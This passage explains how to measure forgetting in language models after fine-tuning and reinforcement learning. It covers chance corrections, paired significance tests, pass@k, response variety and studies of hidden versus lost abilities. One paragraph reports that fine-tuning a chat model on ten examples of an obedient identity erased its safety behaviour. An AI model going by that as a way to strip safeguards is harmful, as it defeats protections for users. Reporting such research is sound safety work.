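In the example, the chance term is 0.2/3 × 0.24, or 1.6%, so corrected forgetting is 7.4%. The same term applies to backward transfer and reduces it from 5% to 3.4%. (The paper's own illustration, in which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, corrects forgetting from 10% to about 6%. Its formula gives 8%.)

The most the model could have forgotten is the share of answers it really knew:

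ceiling = (k × a − 1) / (k − 1) = (4 × 0.8 − 1) / 3 = 73.3%

It therefore lost about a tenth of what it knew.

#### When the model guesses the same questions twice

The factor 1 − b is the error rate over the whole test. Using it assumes that a question the model had to guess the answer to before training is no harder for it afterwards than any other question. It seems more likely that the model has to guess again, and a guess is wrong 75% of the time. The chance term is then 0.2/3 × 0.75, or 5%, and corrected forgetting falls to 4%.

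The interpretation of the gains changes even more. If the model guesses again on the 200 questions it got wrong, it should get 50 right by luck, which is exactly the number gained. We would expect these results from a model that forgot roughly 53 facts and learned nothing, but its backward transfer under the published correction would be 3.4%.

The larger correction can also be wrong. A model that doesn't know an answer may favour the same option every time, and then guessing produces few or no changes. An evaluator should therefore report the uncorrected counts along with any correction. If the model samples its answers, running the unchanged model twice shows how many answers change without training.

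### Testing whether the change is real

Because the same questions appear in both tests, the evaluator can use a paired significance test. McNemar's test looks only at the 140 questions whose result changed. If training had no overall effect, each change would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. With a small correction for working with whole numbers:

χ² = (|90 − 50| − 1)² / (90 + 50) = 10.9

A value this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand tests (p ≈ 0.001). Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives p ≈ 0.03, because that calculation ignores how many answers stayed the same.

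The bootstrap gives a range for the change in accuracy rather than a yes-or-no answer. The evaluator draws 1,000 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats and keeping each question's two results together, then calculates the change in accuracy. After 10,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the results would be losses of about 1.7 to 6.3 points. The same procedure gives a range of about 7.2% to 10.8% for uncorrected forgetting.

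McNemar's test can't detect losses that gains cancel out. If the model had lost 90 answers and gained 90, the test would find no effect, so it can only supplement the count of lost answers.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tests whether models still follow IFEval constraints when the prompt also gives them other work. It pools 270 results for its bootstrap, though they come from three runs of each of 90 prompts. Runs of the same prompt tend to give similar results, so pooling them probably makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Resampling whole prompts, with all their runs, would avoid this problem.

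#### Correcting for many benchmarks

A developer who runs 12 benchmarks and counts p < 0.05 as significant on each has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.004. The loss in the example would still be significant. If the developer tested 100 subject areas instead, the threshold would be 0.0005 and the same loss would not be significant.

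Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which results count as significant. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* makes 18 comparisons and warns readers that it has not corrected for them. At the corrected threshold of 0.0028, one of the drops it reports for OpenAI's o4-mini would remain significant (p = 0.002), but another would not (p = 0.010). *InstructReplay* applies the correction across all 36 pairs of models it compares in each setting.

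A strict threshold also makes real losses easier to miss. When the aim is to find damage, a sensible compromise is to retest an ability on new questions whenever its loss is significant before correction, and to apply the correction before reporting a result.

### What happens to released models

Harmon and colleagues applied their measures to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 multiple-choice benchmarks that cover nearly 100 subject areas. The models wrote out their reasoning and ended with the letter of an option. These are some of the corrected totals:

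| Training | Model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7% | 9.1% |
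| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Reasoning, large code dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning, large mathematics dataset | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

The paper describes forgetting as low to moderate overall, which fits most of the rows. Forgetting was usually lower in larger models. Among the s1.1 models, it fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion.

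The balance of losses and gains varied by subject. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.3% of the mathematics questions and gained 19.3%. In the group labelled "culture", it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%. That group contains only two tasks, one about sport and one about recommending films, so the result is weak evidence that instruction tuning damages cultural knowledge in general. Much of the gain in mathematics probably comes from better use of what the base model already knew, as Harmon and colleagues acknowledge.

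Averaging a model's weights from before and after training did not reliably reduce forgetting. In one case, the averaged model repeated words and phrases and often failed to reach an answer.

Some of the measured forgetting comes from noise or from differences in the prompts. The models sampled their answers, so even an unchanged model would get some different results the second time. INTELLECT-2 seems to have changed very little under further reinforcement learning, and it had 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. This suggests the noise is small for a strong model, though it may be larger for weaker ones. Base models received worked examples to teach them the answer format and tuned models did not, so in comparisons between the two, the prompt changed along with the weights.

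### Why other studies find collapse

The *InstructReplay* experiments found an average loss of 28.1 points after ordinary fine-tuning, several times the typical figure in the table. The difference in counting methods can't explain this gap, because *InstructReplay* measures the drop in each benchmark's score, which is never larger than the share of questions lost. Counting question by question would have given a figure at least as large.

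Most of the difference probably comes from the training data. The *InstructReplay* models trained only on short factual answers from one domain, whereas most models in Harmon and colleagues' study trained on large and varied datasets. The exceptions support this explanation. OpenMath2 lost 28.8% of the questions out of a possible 54.5%, or more than half of its measurable knowledge.

The tests differ too. A model that has learned to answer in five words can still choose the right option on a multiple-choice test, but it can't write a letter that meets an IFEval constraint. Multiple-choice tests also don't measure changes in default behaviour, which Thede and colleagues found was among the areas training affected most.

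Scoring can affect how much forgetting is measured in both kinds of study. Harmon and colleagues read the Nemotron models' responses and found answers inside Python code, and numbers where the prompt had asked for letters. The scoring program could count these as forgetting. Unreadable answers also added to the measured losses in *InstructReplay*.

Training settings can produce almost any result between these extremes. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 examples of a Chinese task, judging the stance of a text, and changed only the learning rate:

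| Learning rate | Gain on the new task | Retention on other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0000001 | +12.0 points | 97.0% |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 | 89.6% |
| 0.000003 | +9.7 | 82.2% |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 | 32.9% |

The lowest rate was best on both measures, so the model did not have to forget in order to learn. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

Selection may widen the gap further, because developers usually test a model before releasing it and are unlikely to publish one that can no longer answer ordinary questions. A study of released models therefore shows what careful training can achieve. Someone who fine-tunes a small model on one narrow dataset with default settings should expect losses closer to those in *InstructReplay*.

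### Lost or only hidden

A wrong answer after training doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge. Training may have changed how the model responds, or what it takes the prompt to be asking for. An evaluator can test for this by giving the model some help that doesn't contain the answer:

| Help | Control |
| --- | --- |
| Solved examples of other questions in the prompt | Give the original model the same examples |
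| The same question in another language or layout | Give the original model the same new prompt |
| The first few words of a suitable response | Give both models the same opening |
| Brief retraining on other questions of the same kind | Retrain a model that never had the ability |

The controls are necessary because ten solved examples may be enough to teach a simple task to a model that has never done it. If they are, a fine-tuned model's success with those examples doesn't show that it remembered the task.

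#### Changing the prompt

Harmon and colleagues found large apparent losses of knowledge when they tested Qwen's coding models with an ordinary chat prompt. When asked about a US president, a model might answer and then continue with code, or put the answer inside the code. Most of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included solved examples. The coding models had become worse at following the instruction but had kept most of the knowledge.

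Kotha and colleagues (2024) changed the language of the prompt. They argue that fine-tuning biases how a model infers the task, so that it performs the trained task on prompts that resemble the training data. A model trained on English examples may do this with any English question. The same question in French resembles the training data less, so the older ability can reappear. A failure in French could mean that the ability is lost or only that the model is worse at French, so researchers also need to test the original model on the translated question.

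The opening of a response can have a similar effect. Wei, Su and colleagues found that training on constraints led models to start their answers to mathematics problems with the result instead of a first step. The models' probabilities changed most at the first token. When the researchers controlled the opening, it affected how often the model found a correct solution in repeated attempts. This suggests that training had mainly changed how the model started a problem and had not broadly erased its ability to reason.

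#### Retraining on other questions

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented people so that retraining couldn't supply the answers. They pretrained a model on the birthdays, universities, employers and other details of 100,000 people, then trained it to answer questions about them. When they began training on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in 150 steps.

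To test what remained, they retrained the model once on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model at step 150 and to 96% for the model at the end of training. Someone's invented birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so the model must still have stored most of the facts. They argue that it had lost the ability to apply that knowledge to the old task, which they call spurious forgetting. The repair was not trivial, because half of the old set would be about 300,000 questions if each of the six details had one question.

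A second experiment had more dramatic results but provides weaker evidence. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that told it to adopt a new, fully obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. But ten refusals may be enough to teach a model to refuse almost anything. To show that the earlier safety training had survived, the researchers would need to train a model without it on the same ten refusals, and check that the repaired model still answers harmless requests.

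#### How facts can disappear and return

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that a model can recover some forgotten facts without retraining on old material. They pretrained a model on two sets of invented people, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped only with those of set B. Recall of set A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, then slowly declined.

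Their explanation begins with what the facts have in common. A model represents each fact internally as a list of numbers, and the questions about different people share part of their representation. Early in fine-tuning, the new answers all push in a similar direction. In a simplified model, the representation *h* of every old fact therefore moves in the same way:

rate of change of h = −α × (average error signal from the new facts)

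Here α is the strength of the shared part. The shift makes the new answers more likely for every question, which hides the facts in set A, but it barely changes how the old facts differ from one another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with those too. Training then reverses it if the network has a normalisation layer, which keeps the size of a representation fixed. Small changes specific to each fact continue to build up and cause the lasting loss.

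Palit and colleagues tested this account by subtracting the shared shift in a trained model, which eliminated the collapse. When the new people's details overlapped with both old sets, recall of both sets declined slowly, so there was no sudden collapse to reverse. In a pretrained language model, recall recovered by itself only when the new people's names did not help predict their answers, so continued training is a poor general remedy.

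Evaluators should test several checkpoints, because the same low score can appear early in training, when the facts are only hidden, or late, when the model has lost some of them. The distinction matters less to users, who get a wrong answer either way, than to developers, because a hidden ability may need only a better prompt or a short repair, while a lost one has to be taught again.

### Abilities that become rare

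An ability can also survive as something the model does once in a hundred attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Running exactly *k* attempts gives an unstable estimate, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generate a larger number *n* and count the correct ones, *c*. For each problem:

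pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no correct attempt. The benchmark's score is the average pass@k over its problems. If two of ten attempts are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ gives 67%, because it uses an estimated success rate, which biases the result.

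A model can lead at one attempt and trail at many. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) illustrates this with three imaginary problems. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives one model success rates of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and the other 5%, 10% and 25%. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is exact when the true success rate *p* is known, gives these averages:

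| Attempts | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53% | 13% |
| 10 | 67% | 67% |
| 20 | 67% | 84% |
| 100 | 70% | 99.8% |

The first model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has almost no chance of solving the hardest problem.

#### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models, which they compared before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes good solutions more frequent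 without creating new ones, and that it leaves models unable to solve some problems they could solve before.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, although a model with 128 attempts may guess the right number. The researchers read solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming tasks, where it is hard to guess a program that passes a set of tests.

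Sampling settings are a more serious concern. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100, because many attempts help only if they differ. Yue and colleagues' main comparison used 0.6 for every model. Reinforcement learning tends to make responses more alike, so a trained model might recover some of its coverage at a higher temperature. A fair comparison would use each model's best temperature for each *k*, chosen using a separate set of problems.

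In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) confirm the decline but dispute the conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They explain this by the effect of further training on problems the model can already solve. In training, the model makes eight attempts at a problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts at almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it continues to concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. The loss could therefore hide real progress on other problems.

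Their evidence for such progress is that some problems with no correct answer in 256 attempts became solvable during training, though more problems were eventually lost. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a problem that the base model solves on average once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of producing no success in 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of producing at least one in another 256. A second set of 256 attempts by the base model would show how many problems become "solvable" without training. In a separate experiment that avoids this difficulty, the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and overall pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

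Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, also treat the narrowing as avoidable. They track each problem's success rate *m* at successive checkpoints, with *m\** as its best value so far:

attained gain = average of (m\* − m at the start)

unrecovered loss = average of (m\* − m now)

The change in pass@1 is gains minus losses, so a rising score can still conceal forgetting. The researchers collected successful solutions from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, either in the order the model had produced them or shuffled. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the original order gave an unrecovered loss of 7.9 points and a pass@64 of 51.9%, compared with 3.6 points and 59.4% when the same solutions were shuffled. The original order had a lower pass@64 in five of six settings, although the difference was sometimes tiny. Replaying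 earlier successes during the ordered training raised pass@64 in all six settings, and replay also preserved more coverage during reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment shows that the order of the training data alone can cause forgetting. During reinforcement learning, the model's current behaviour determines which solutions it produces and which problems it can still learn from. Old solutions therefore drop out of the training data even when the set of problems never changes.

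A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the dispute unresolved. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that shrinkage and expansion can both occur, at different stages of training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) instead distinguishes problems by difficulty. Concentrating on a preferred solution helps with easy problems, while those at the edge of the model's ability need varied attempts.

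Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a solution to be "in" the base model. A language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write almost any solution. A more useful test is whether it finds one within a number of attempts that somebody would pay for. There is good evidence that standard RLVR often reduces coverage at 256 attempts, but the evidence that it must do so is weak, since changing the choice of problems or replaying old successes can prevent at least some of the loss.

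### Measuring the variety of responses

Pass@k needs a way to check answers, which doesn't exist for requests such as "Suggest a name for my café". For such requests, an evaluator can sample many responses to the same prompt and measure how much they differ. Chen, Zheng and colleagues note that researchers have long observed that responses become less varied after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences.

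The measures that are easiest to compute are based on wording, such as the share of distinct phrases or the first words of each response. Wei and colleagues, for example, sorted responses to mathematics problems by whether they opened with a derivation or an answer. Such counts are easy to repeat at every checkpoint, but they can miss repeated ideas, because a model can word the same suggestion differently each time.

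A model judge can compare the ideas behind different responses. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* gave a judge two programs for the same problem, with a summary of each, and asked whether the underlying ideas were the same. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and the share of pairs judged different is a simple measure of variety.

If the evaluator can sort the responses into approaches, the effective number of approaches is also informative:

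effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Each *s* is the share of responses that use one approach. If a model solves a problem in four ways, each 25% of the time, its effective number is 4. If fine-tuning changes the shares to 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the model still uses all four approaches, but its effective number falls to about 1.4.

Nonsensical responses also vary, so the evaluator should count only responses that are correct or meet a minimum standard. The evaluator must also use the same temperature before and after training, and preferably repeat the comparison at several temperatures, because a loss that disappears at a slightly higher temperature is easy to fix.

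Less variety is fine when someone asks for the boiling point of water, but not when they ask repeatedly for story ideas. Variety is useful for later training even when a task has one right answer. With the form of RLVR that Wei and colleagues used, a model learns from a problem only when some of its attempts succeed and others fail. They trained a model first on constraints and then on mathematics, and after 20 steps of the second stage, the share of mathematics problems with mixed results had fallen from 33.6% to 1.6%. The model was solving more problems than at the start of that stage, but almost none were left that it could learn from in further training.
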